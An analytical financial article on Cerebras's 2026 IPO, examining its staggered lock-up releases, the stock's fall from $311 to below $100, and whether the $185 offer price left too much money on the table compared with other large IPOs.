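Profit is a poor basis for valuing Cerebras, which would have made a loss in 2025 without the gain on its forward contract. GamesBeat reported 2025 net income of $88 million alongside a $95 billion valuation, but the $88 million was only the portion belonging to ordinary shareholders before the IPO. The valuation also covers the shares that replaced the preferred stock, so the comparable profit is the full $237.8 million.

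## What happened to the price and the supply of shares after the first day

The lock-up kept about five-sixths of Cerebras's shares off the market on the first day and released them in stages until 9 November. Over the same months the stock fell from $311.07 to less than a third of that. The dates only partly support the obvious explanation that the extra supply pushed the price down.

### The release schedule

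A traditional lock-up bars all existing shareholders from selling for about 180 days, then ends for all of them at once. Cerebras set out a more complicated schedule in its final prospectus. Employees other than directors and senior executives could sell up to 2.5 million shares from 6:00 a.m. on the first trading day. They could sell another 2.5 million from the next morning if the stock first closed above $246.05, which was 133% of the offer price.

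The first close of $311.07 met that condition, so employees could sell the second batch from 15 May. Otherwise they would have had to wait until after the first-quarter results in late June, when the stock was below $171. If they sold all 2.5 million shares at the 15 May close, they made at least $270 million more than they would have in late June.

The table compares each release with the first-day float of at most 37 million shares.

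| Date | Most shares released | Compared with the first-day float |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 2.5 million | 7% (already counted in the float) |
| 15 May | 2.5 million | 7% |
| 25 June, after first-quarter results | 27.7 million | 75% |
| 14 August, after second-quarter results | 36.4 million | 98% |
| 19 August, 2 September and 16 September | 14.6 million each | 39% each |
| 30 September, 14 October and 28 October | 19.4 million each | 52% each |
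| 9 November | The rest, about 47 million | About 127% |

The two share releases tied to results came on the second trading day after Cerebras reported. The last release was due on the second trading day after third-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever came first. Cerebras reported those results on 12 November, so the 180-day limit came first.

The prospectus gives no number for the final lock-up release, but the earlier releases add up to 78.5% of each holder's eligible shares, which leaves 21.5%, or about 47 million shares. The eligible total of roughly 218 million is larger than the number of existing shares under lock-up because it includes stock options and awards that would vest by 9 November.

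These numbers are upper limits, since nobody had to sell. Federal rules also limited how much each director or other insider could sell in three months to 1% of the Class A shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever was greater. More than eight million shares traded on an average day in the autumn, so that limit probably held back very few of them. On the first day of trading, Cerebras also filed its *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered 6.8 million shares for resale by current and former staff and directors, though the lock-up still determined when they could sell.

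### The price from May to December

Reports differ on the size of the stock's fall on 15 May because they use different starting prices. The stock closed at $279.72, according to YCharts' *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)* (2026) and MarketBeat (2026). That was 10% below the first day's closing price and 20% below its opening price. Daily falls are usually measured from the previous close, so 10% is the right figure.

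| Date | Closing price | Compared with $185 | Compared with $311.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | $279.72 | +51% | −10% |
| 5 June | $201.01 | +9% | −35% |
| 25 June | Below $171 | At least −8% | At least −45% |
| 12 August | About $262 | +42% | −16% |
| 31 August | $184.24 | −0.4% | −41% |
| 30 September | $177.65 | −4% | −43% |
| 2 October | $166.43 | −10% | −46% |
| 4 November | $91.85 | −50% | −70% |
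| 11 November | About $102 | −45% | −67% |
| 20 November | $82.67 | −55% | −73% |
| 30 November | About $99.56 | −46% | −68% |

The stock fell 20% on 24 June, closing below the offer price for the first time, and lost another 7.6% the next day, according to *Cerebras两日一度暴跌30%* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The 25 June close was therefore below $171. By 12 August the stock had recovered to $262.06, the price listed that day on 24/7 Wall St.'s *CBRS Archives* page.

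The August and September figures come from Digrin's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026), a table of month-end prices. Its May and October figures agree with other sources, but its June figure of $221 is harder to believe, because the stock would have had to rise at least 29% in the last three trading days of June.

The lowest close in these sources is $82.67 on 20 November, from Earnings Feed's *CBRS* (2026). The latest is $99.56 on 30 November, implied by Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), which reports that the stock was up 26.67% at $126.11 at 10:40 the next morning. On 2 December, the headline of *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026), on the German site Finanzen.net plus, described the stock as still below its offer price.

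### The news behind the main moves

Profit margins explain much of the June fall. Cerebras reported first-quarter results after the market closed on 23 June and forecast 2026 revenue of $855–865 million, above the about $825 million analysts expected. But it expected its core gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to drop from 46.5% in the first quarter to 36–38% in the second. It also forecast a core operating loss of 28–32% of revenue for the year. "Core" figures are the company's own measure, which leaves out stock awards and the accounting cost of warrants given to customers. Yang adds that investors were already selling chip stocks generally because they feared demand would slow.

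The stock fell 16% in August after Cerebras reported its second-quarter results, according to Reuters. The core gross margin was 41%, and the company raised its full-year forecast from 38–41% to 41–43%, according to Equibles (2026), a stock-data site. Stock-award expense of $377 million accounted for most of the $450.5 million net loss. The stock had risen by about a third between the end of July and the results, according to Digrin, so investors may have been expecting even more.

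On 17 August the stock rose about 17% to roughly $256 as investors reconsidered how much business OpenAI would bring, according to SentiSense's *Cerebras Shares Surge Up to 17% on OpenAI Partnership* (2026). Dependence on one customer also hurt the stock. Another reported cause of its falls was news that OpenAI had run a fast model on Nvidia chips. OpenAI had already committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity, so the threat was mainly to orders beyond that. But speed was Cerebras's main selling point, and if Nvidia's chips were fast enough for OpenAI, other customers might also decide they did not need a second supplier.

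The third-quarter results, released on 12 November, were mixed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported revenue of $210.8 million, slightly below the $214.7 million analysts expected. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) compared core revenue of $230.9 million with the same forecast and reported that it was higher. The gross margin was only 20%, against an expected 35.7%, but Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue to $940–960 million and had just signed a cloud deal with Microsoft.

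The stock first rose 17% as investors responded to the good news, Wheatley (2026) reported that evening in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*. The gain did not last. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $108.72 in its 15 November report, and five days later the stock was 24% lower.

The rise on 1 December followed the Nvidia partnership. In the joint system, Nvidia's machines process a user's prompt and Cerebras's machines generate the answer. The companies did not disclose financial terms. Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, wrote that the deal was "further disproving the view that the product is a flash in the pan", Inquisitr reported. Barclays was one of the four lead banks in the IPO, so it was not a neutral judge.

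### Whether the share releases pushed the price down

The stock's first big fall was from $303.63 on 19 May to $201.01 on 5 June, a loss of 34%. The lock-up released no shares between 15 May and 25 June, so the locked-up shares cannot have caused the fall, unless buyers were already staying away because they knew more shares would be released. Investors who had bought in the IPO could sell throughout this period, and many may have done so.

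The share price then rose 18% on 8 June, also without any change in the lock-up. Banks had just begun publishing research on the company, with price targets of $250–340, and other chip stocks were rising too, according to Invezz's *Cerebras jumps 17% as Wall Street backs the Nvidia challenger's AI strategy* (2026).

The next table shows what happened around the releases for which there are usable prices.

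| Release | Price change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | −10% on the day | IPO investors were due to receive their shares |
| 25 June | −7.6% on the day, after −20% the day before | First-quarter results; volatile chip stocks |
| 14 August | Little change, then about +17% the next trading day | Second-quarter results; optimism about OpenAI |
| 30 September | −6% over the following two trading days | – |
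| 14 October | −5% in the first minutes of trading | The stock had already lost 9% in two days |
| 28 October | −18% over the following five trading days | Nvidia was falling from its October peak |
| 9 November | +12.7% from 6 to 11 November | Nvidia fell 6.9% |

Five of the seven releases coincided with a fall in the share price, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Equibles puts the stock's volatility at 112% a year, or about 7% on a typical day, so the falls on 25 June and 14 October were ordinary for Cerebras. The 14 October figure, from Google Finance (2026), also covers only the first seven minutes of trading.

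Employees probably did not cause most of the fall on 15 May. Even if they had sold all 2.5 million of their newly released shares that day, those sales would have made up only 15% of the roughly 17.1 million shares traded.

The largest share release with a published number did not visibly lower the price. If the stock fell 16% from about $262 after the August results, it was at about $220 on 13 August. SentiSense's figures imply a close of about $219 on 14 August, the day holders could first sell another 36.4 million shares. This comparison is weak evidence because SentiSense is an investing app and a weak source. Added supply is a more plausible explanation for the fall later in the month, since the stock lost 28% between 17 and 31 August and the lock-up released 14.6 million shares on 19 August.

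The evidence that added supply lowered the price is strongest in October. Cerebras published no quarterly results between 12 August and 12 November, so results cannot explain why the stock fell 47.5% in the 20 trading days to 4 November. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost only 1.3% over those days, according to Equibles. The stock kept falling after Cerebras announced a partnership with Oracle on 27 October. Two share releases in this period let holders sell up to 38.8 million shares, slightly more than the number available to trade on the first day.

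But much of the October fall had started before the first of those releases. The stock fell from about $175 on 7 October to $149 on the 13th. *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Sets New 12-Month Low* (Byerly, 2026) recorded a drop from $164.17 to about $152 during 12 October alone.

Chip stocks were also doing much worse than the wider market. EconoTimes reported that by 11 November Nvidia was 29% below its October peak. Cerebras had lost about 42% since 7 October. The periods do not match exactly, but a fall in line with Nvidia's would account for more than half of Cerebras's loss. A young company with large losses and few customers could easily fall further than Nvidia on the same bad news.

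The two stocks did not always move together. Cerebras rose across the final release of shares while Nvidia fell. Under either the supply explanation or the chip-stock explanation, Cerebras should have fallen. Nvidia was a poor guide to the industry that week because it had to name an interim chief executive.

Even complete daily prices would not be enough to determine whether the share releases lowered the price. From 14 August to 9 November the releases were never more than two weeks apart, so any fall in those months came within a week of one. Cerebras had also tied two of the biggest releases to its results, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new shares from that of the results.

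Investors had known the release schedule since May. If they expected heavy selling on 14 October, they had reason to sell on the 12th, so a steady price on the 14th could mean that the price had already fallen. Some holders may also have been able to lock in a price before their release date. Cerebras warned that some of its older agreements with shareholders did not specifically forbid hedging, for example by betting against the stock. Its own policy barred current directors and staff from hedging but did not cover outside investors.

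Records of who sold would be better evidence, but the available ones are incomplete. According to Equibles, insiders sold a net $259 million of stock in the 90 days to early November, and none bought. Even if they had sold it all at the 4 November closing price, the lowest up to then, that would be only 2.8 million shares, about a third of an average day's trading. Four insiders sold another $9 million on 18 November. These figures leave out ordinary employees and most venture funds, which held far more of the released shares and generally do not have to report each sale.

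The releases may also have helped short sellers, who probably had few shares to borrow in May. By early November they had sold 19.9 million shares short, up about 41% in a month and over half the size of the first-day float. Easier borrowing probably explains some of that growth, but a falling price also attracts short sellers.

The added supply of shares probably lowered the price over the six months. A shortage of shares had probably helped push the price to $350 on the first day, so ending the shortage should have brought it down. But the size of the effect is unknown, and the releases cannot explain the fall before 25 June.

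### Why companies stagger lock-ups

If the lock-up had ended on a single date, Cerebras would have released about 218 million shares and options at once, nearly six times the first-day float. Investors expecting this might have sold for weeks beforehand. Smaller releases allow more time to find buyers. In early June, about 5.4 million Cerebras shares traded on an average day, so even the 27.7 million released later that month equalled about five days of trading.

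Insiders know more than the public just before a company reports results, so releasing their shares two trading days afterwards lets buyers see the same numbers first. Gradual releases can also make the price more reliable, because a larger float gives sceptics more shares to sell or borrow.

Employees have the most to gain from an early release, since much of their wealth may be in one stock. An employee with 10,000 eligible shares who sold 750 at each of the first two closes would have received about $443,000 before tax. If the lock-up had applied to those 1,500 shares until 9 November, they would have been worth about $153,000 at the close two days later.

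The people who bought those shares took the loss instead, which is one argument for a single late date. Such a date stops insiders from selling during the excitement of the first few days, when the public knows least about how the company will perform. It also treats existing holders alike, whereas the Cerebras schedule let ordinary employees sell 15% of their eligible shares by the second day but made the venture funds wait until 25 June to sell any.

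From mid-August, more Cerebras shares became available for sale about every two weeks, so anyone thinking of buying had a reason to wait for the next release. A company with a single release date in November may have a worse week then, but its investors don't spend the whole autumn expecting more shares to reach the market.

The first-day trigger seems the least useful part of the design. It released extra shares only when the price was high, which makes sense as a way to relieve a shortage, but 2.5 million shares were far too few given how many orders the banks had left unfilled. A much larger release on the second day might have brought the price down sooner, at the expense of existing holders who wanted to sell later.

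## Judging whether $185 was the right price

Investors who bought Cerebras shares at the $185 offer price had gained $126.07 a share by the first day's close. That comes to $3.78 billion on the original 30 million shares, or $4.35 billion including the 4.5 million sold under the underwriters' option. Economists call this gain "money left on the table" because the company would have received it, less the banks' fee, if it had sold the same shares at the closing price.

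At $311.07 a share, Cerebras could have raised the same $6.38 billion by selling about 20.5 million shares, 14 million fewer than it did. Existing holders would then have kept 90% of the company instead of 84.3%.

That calculation leaves out the offer price's effect on the later trading price. A company that sells at a higher price can raise the same amount with fewer shares, so each share is worth more. In an example in *The Future of the New Issues Market* (2002), a company can raise $78 million by selling 7.8 million shares at $10 or 6 million at $13. The stock then trades at $12 in the first case and $13 in the second.

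At the first close, Cerebras's 219.6 million shares were worth $68.31 billion. If the company had raised the same money at the full market price, it would have had the same business and the same cash, so the 185.1 million existing shares would have been worth

($68.31 billion − $6.38 billion) ÷ 185.1 million = about $334.57 each.

Cerebras would have needed to sell only 19.1 million new shares at that price. By this calculation, the low offer price cost existing holders $23.50 a share, or $4.35 billion in total, which is exactly what the IPO investors gained.

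### How the discount compares with earlier IPOs

Jay Ritter, an emeritus finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps records of US IPOs going back decades. His *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm* (Ritter, 2025) ranks them by the first-day gain on the shares sold, excluding the underwriters' option. Visa left $5.08 billion on the table in 2008, Airbnb $3.94 billion in 2020 and Snowflake, a data company, $3.75 billion in 2020. Cerebras ranks third, at $3.78 billion.

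Cerebras has since dropped to fifth at best on Ritter's list, because SpaceX left more than $14 billion on the table in June and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, left nearly as much in November. Ritter doesn't adjust the list for inflation, so it favours recent sales. He also leaves out the Chinese company Alibaba, which left $8.3 billion in 2014, because it sold certificates representing its shares rather than the shares themselves.

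Cerebras alone left slightly more money on the table than all 72 US IPOs of 2024 combined, based on the yearly totals in *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026). The same tables show that a 68% first-day gain is unusual.

| IPOs | Average first-day return |
|---|---|
| All, 1980–2025 | 19.0% |
| Technology companies, 1980–2025 | 31.2% |
| All, 2025 | 29.3% |
| Priced above their first range, 2020–2025 | 51% |
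| Priced above their first range, 1999–2000 | 122% |
| Cerebras | 68% |

A minority of very large gains pulls these averages up. The median IPO since 1980 rose only 7%.

The best comparison for Cerebras is with recent IPOs that also priced above their first range, which gained an average of 51% on their first day. If Cerebras had closed at the same $311.07 with that average gain, its offer price would have been about $206 and it would have raised about $725 million more. The other $3.6 billion of investors' first-day gain is typical for such IPOs, though that does not make it a good deal for the company.

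The discount was also very large compared with the fee Cerebras paid its banks. Loughran and Ritter (2002) found that the average IPO left $9.1 million on the table, about twice the banks' fee. Cerebras left 29 times its fee. The ratio was so high partly because the fee was so low, but even with a fee of 7% of the proceeds, it would have been nearly ten.

### Other large technology IPOs of 2025 and 2026

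| Company | Trading began | First-day return | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figma (design software) | July 2025 | +250% | 35% below the offer price after six months |
| Cerebras | May 2026 | +68% | About 45% below the offer price after six months |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | +19% | About 50% below its peak by late July |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | +17% | Had traded for only about two weeks by early December |

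Levine (2026) reported the six-month figure for Figma, and EconoTimes reported the one for Cerebras. Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, rose 168% on its first day in June 2025, so gains far above 68% were not rare for well-known technology companies at the time.

SpaceX and Anthropic left much larger sums on the table than Cerebras because they sold far more stock. Tully (2026), in *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX's blockbuster IPO*, put the SpaceX total at $16.7 billion including the underwriters' option, or 0.8% of the company's value at the first close. The equivalent for Cerebras is 6.4%, about eight times as high.

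The figures for Anthropic are less certain. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) gives $14.3 billion before the option, but the offer price of $83, the close of $97.17 and the $81.34 billion raised imply about $13.9 billion. Tully's headline figure of $20 billion also includes the option and a private sale of $26 billion in shares to Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and others.

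Figma's IPO shows that a first-day price can be a poor measure of a company's value. Its shares rose 250% on the first day but were 35% below the offer price six months later, so someone who bought at the first close had lost 81%. Someone who bought Cerebras at its first close had lost 67% by 11 November.

### The case that the banks sold too cheaply

The banks chose which investors received $4.35 billion of gains, and many of those investors were probably regular clients. In the case of SpaceX, Tully argued that funds allotted cheap shares may reward the bankers with profitable trading business. He did not accuse the Cerebras banks of this, but they had much the same incentive.

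Cerebras paid its banks 2.35% of the proceeds. If they had sold all 34.5 million shares at $311.07 instead of $185, their fee would have been about $102 million higher. That is 2.35% of what their clients gained from the lower price. If those clients returned more than that in extra trading commissions, the banks did better by pricing low, ignoring the cost of handling the trades.

Loughran and Ritter (2004) discuss theories in which underwriters benefit in this way from excessive discounts. It is harder to explain why companies allow these discounts. In one of these theories, from Ljungqvist and Wilhelm (2003), managers went along with them during the internet bubble of 1999–2000. Cerebras's managers had at least one possible reason to do the same, since they could choose people to receive up to 1.5 million reserved shares at $185. But the company's founders and early investors owned far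 more stock, and the low price cost them money.

The banks also can't easily claim they didn't know about the demand, since they had the limit orders that Bloomberg Law reported. Pricing at $192, the most the SEC's 20% allowance permitted for the same number of shares, would have raised another $241.5 million before fees. Orders were many times the size of the offering, so it seems unlikely that an extra $7 a share would have driven away enough buyers to matter.

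There is no evidence that anyone rewarded the banks for an allotment of shares. Nobody has published the allotments or how much business the recipients later gave the underwriters. Cerebras could also see the institutions' orders, so if the price was a favour to the banks' clients, the company either agreed to it or did not object strongly enough.

### What the discount may have bought

A company may accept a low price to make sure the sale goes through. Cerebras had already withdrawn one IPO, and a second failure could have hurt its standing with customers, lenders and employees. A successful sale at $250 would have raised about $2.2 billion more after fees than the sale at $185. Suppose a failed sale would have reduced the value of the existing shares by $50 each, or about $9.3 billion in total. The expected loss from trying for $250 would then have exceeded the expected gain if the chance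 of failure was above 19%.

The $50 is an invented figure. Orders were 20 times the size of the offering, so the chance of failure at $190 or $200 was surely much lower than 19%. The argument is stronger for $250 or $300, where the banks had less reason to trust the orders. The banks also had to commit to buying the shares before they knew the opening price.

According to the theory of partial adjustment, a discount can also pay funds for telling the banks what they think the shares are worth. It may have other benefits, such as publicity. Cerebras wanted to become better known to possible partners, and a 68% gain is good advertising. But the $4.35 billion discount would have been very expensive advertising, at more than eight times the company's 2025 revenue.

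In 1986, the economist Kevin Rock proposed another reason, usually called the winner's curse. Some investors know which IPOs are good and order only those. Investors who can't tell order shares in every IPO, so they get few shares in the good ones, where they compete with informed investors, and plenty in the bad ones.

Suppose that half of all IPOs are worth $120 a share and half are worth $80, and that every company charges the average, $100. An uninformed investor orders 100 shares in one of each kind:

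| | Shares received | Gain or loss per share at a $100 offer price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good IPO, also ordered by informed investors | 20 | +$20 | +$400 |
| Bad IPO, avoided by informed investors | 100 | −$20 | −$2,000 |
| Both | 120 | | −$1,600 |

The average IPO in this example is fairly priced, but the investor still loses $1,600. Such investors will stop buying unless companies lower the offer price. They break even at $86.67, where the gain on 20 good shares ($667) equals the loss on 100 bad ones. At that price, the average first-day return is about 15%, not far from Ritter's long-run average of 19%.

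This may help explain why IPOs in general are cheap, but it is a poor explanation for Cerebras. The banks had far more orders than shares, so they did not need to attract uninformed investors to this sale. A discount also compensates such investors only if they receive it. Most individuals could not buy at $185, and those who bought in the opening auction at $350 received no discount.

Ritter (2011), in *Equilibrium in the IPO Market*, doubts that popular theories based on unequal information can explain the size of typical IPO discounts, and looks instead to the structure of the market and the aims of underwriters. His objection is even stronger for a gain of 68%. These theories give good reasons for some discount, but none can explain one near $126 a share without very generous assumptions.

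The large holders did not complain in public. Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) valued the stake of Benchmark, an early investor, at $5.5 billion after the first day, against the $268 million it had invested. On the earlier calculation, the low offer price cost Benchmark about $415 million. Benchmark partner Eric Vishria nevertheless played down the IPO in comments to Morningstar, comparing it to the day professional sports teams draft college players, which is a poor guide to how a career will go. Benchmark was keeping its shares, so the price several years later mattered much more to it.

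### The case that the first-day price was too high

Money left on the table measures a mistake by the seller only if the closing price was sensible, and there are good reasons to doubt that $311.07 was. At most 37 million shares could trade, sceptics could borrow few of them to sell short, and many people who wanted shares in the IPO had just learned that they would receive none.

Axios listed several concerns about Cerebras, including its dependence on a few customers and the electricity its planned growth would require, but concluded that none had really mattered to buyers amid the enthusiasm for AI. It also warned that the price could fall once insiders began to sell. Levine described demand for the shares as "off the charts" but thought new supply could make the first six months bumpy.

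Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Levine that computer-driven traders had profited from price swings around the day traditional lock-ups end. He preferred to add shares to the market "in an organized and titrated way rather than over a cliff". But very few of those shares became available while the stock was at its highest. Axios expected about 30 million shares to become available on 15 May, whereas the schedule in the prospectus released only 2.5 million that day.

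Other IPOs give this argument mixed support. Anthropic's stock rose 17%, and Ritter told Tully that early trading may have been smoother because many employees and investors had no lock-up and could sell immediately. But SpaceX gained just 19% even though it released only about 5% of its shares, a far smaller proportion than Cerebras did. A small float leads to a large jump only when investors want more shares than are available, and SpaceX was selling $75 billion of stock.

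### Whether Cerebras could have sold every share near $311

Selling all 34.5 million shares at the first-day closing price would have required $10.7 billion from investors, about a sixth of the roughly $67 billion in orders reported on 8 May. But funds had placed those orders at $120 a share, less than half the closing price, and nobody outside the sale knows how many of them were genuine.

The closing price seems to be better evidence. Investors who had received IPO shares could have sold them for about $311 at the end of the day. Those who kept them seem to have thought the shares were worth at least that much. If so, the price reflects the opinion of everyone who held any of the 34.5 million shares, including those who didn't trade.

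The lock-up would have kept the other shares off the market at any offer price, so it does not weaken this argument, although it is often cited against it. If scarcity pushed the stock to $311, Cerebras might have been able to charge for that scarcity itself, because a seller can get a price far above the company's long-run value for a day.

But funds also hold stocks for other reasons. A fund that was allotted 100,000 shares and thought they were worth $250 each could have sold them at $311.07 for $6.1 million more than it thought they were worth. It would still have kept them if it believed a quick sale would cost it more than that in lost future allotments. So we can't tell from a fund's decision to keep its shares whether it would have paid $311.07 the night before.

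Suppose, for example, that funds willing to pay no more than $220 received 24.5 million of the shares and held them for this reason. Other investors then had to buy only the remaining 10 million shares, and they paid $311.07. To sell all 34.5 million shares in the IPO, Cerebras could have charged at most $220. At that price it would have raised $1.2 billion more than it did at $185, or about 28% of the money supposedly left on the table.

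Many of the most eager buyers were also not in the order book, and some may have bought only because the stock was already rising. If the offer price had been $311, the stock might not have jumped, and it might have attracted fewer headlines and buyers.

The unofficial contracts that Gill described implied a share price of about $277 a few hours before the opening, so at least some traders expected one well above $185.

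The table shows what different offer prices would have meant if Cerebras could have sold all 34.5 million shares at each price. The last two columns use the actual closing prices, which a different offer price might have changed.

| Offer price | Extra money raised, before fees | Gain at the first close | Loss by 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 | – | 68% | 45% |
| $192 | $0.24 billion | 62% | 47% |
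| $206 | $0.72 billion | 51% | 50% |
| $220 | $1.21 billion | 41% | 54% |
| $250 | $2.24 billion | 24% | 59% |
| $311.07 | $4.35 billion | 0% | 67% |

Cerebras could very probably have charged $192, and $206 would have been in line with other popular IPOs. Whether $250 was possible depends on the prices investors set in their limit orders. The case for $311.07 is weak, because Cerebras would have had to persuade large funds to buy a stock that had never traded, with no expected profit.

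### What the later fall shows

The price that investors would have paid in May depended on what they knew then. They did not yet know that margins would shrink, that OpenAI would run a fast model on Nvidia's chips, or that chip stocks would fall in the autumn. The stock's fall to about 45% below the offer price by 11 November is therefore weak evidence that the banks set the right price or charged too much.

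The result also depends on which date's share price is used. The $185 price set on 13 May looked much too low on 12 August, almost exactly right on 31 August and much too high in November, though nothing about the original decision had changed.

Cerebras is so volatile that its stock could have fallen this far even from a correct price. In a standard model of random price movements, a stock with the 112% annual volatility that Equibles reported and a fair price of $311.07 would have about a 15% chance of being at $102 or lower six months later. Starting from $185, the chance is about 36%. These estimates are rough, and the volatility figure includes the months of the fall, but they show that one price in November is weak evidence of the right price in May.

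A fall in the share price is not a reason to have charged less, because a company selling something that soon loses value is better off selling it for more. At $311.07 a share, Cerebras would have had another $4.2 billion in cash after fees, and the investors who bought in the IPO would have taken the loss. Investors would have had less goodwill toward the company when it next wanted to sell shares, but the money would have paid for a lot of computing capacity.

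The first three weeks of trading are more informative than the first six months because they came before Cerebras published any quarterly results and before the first large release of locked-up shares. By 5 June, the stock had fallen to $201.01. At that price, the gain on the 34.5 million IPO shares was $552 million, an eighth of the gain at the first close of $311.07. This suggests that much of the demand at $311.07 was short-lived, but the evidence is not conclusive because the stock jumped 18% on the next trading day.

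New stocks commonly fall after the first few weeks. Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), which includes an interview with Ritter, notes that they often do worse than the broader market over the long term. That is a good reason for buyers to be careful with first-day prices, but it describes an average over many companies, and some do very well.

### Other ways to sell the shares

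Tully mentions that SpaceX could have used a Dutch auction to collect the money it left on the table. In a Dutch auction, investors bid for shares and all successful bidders pay the same price, set low enough to sell every share on offer. For Cerebras, this would have let individuals compete with large funds and stopped the banks from choosing the investors. An investor willing to pay $350 could have bid that much on Wednesday and perhaps paid much less.

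Google sold shares by auction at $85 in its 2004 IPO, and they closed the first day at $100.33, according to Ritter's list. That 18% gain was above the 12% average for US IPOs that year. The auction did not eliminate the discount, but one sale is too few to show that auctions work badly.

An auction also risks setting too high a price for a stock like Cerebras. If enthusiastic bidders had pushed the price to $311, the first investors would have been down 35% by 5 June. Large funds that expected this would have bid less or stayed away. An auction could have raised more money for Cerebras, but the sale would have been much less certain.

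A direct listing has no offer price. Existing shareholders start selling on the exchange, and in the usual version the company issues no new shares. The software company Amplitude went public this way in September 2021, and Ritter (2026) lists a case study of it. The method suits a company that wants its shares to trade but does not need money. Cerebras wanted billions of dollars, so it would have had to raise them separately.

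Cerebras could have held a small IPO, or a direct listing, and sold most of its new shares later at the market price. If it had done so within a few days, it might have received close to $300 a share. But a large sale takes time to arrange and usually lowers the price. By 5 June, Cerebras would have received at most $16 a share more than it did in the IPO, after risking a fall in the price for three weeks.

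The simplest alternative was to sell more shares. Anthropic's offering had a plentiful supply, with $81.34 billion of shares sold to the public and many others free to trade immediately. Its modest first-day gain offers some support for this approach, but Anthropic was much bigger and better known than Cerebras, so the comparison is loose.

More supply would probably have reduced the first-day jump without necessarily saving existing holders money. If Cerebras had sold 69 million shares at $185, twice as many as it did, a close of $248 would have left the same $4.35 billion on the table. Existing holders would also have owned a smaller part of the company. They would have gained from a larger sale only if the company had a good use for another $6.4 billion or if they were allowed to sell some of their own shares in the IPO. Releasing more of their shares from the lock-up on the first morning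 would have added supply without issuing new stock, and some of the money first-day buyers paid would have gone to existing holders instead of to investors allotted shares at $185.
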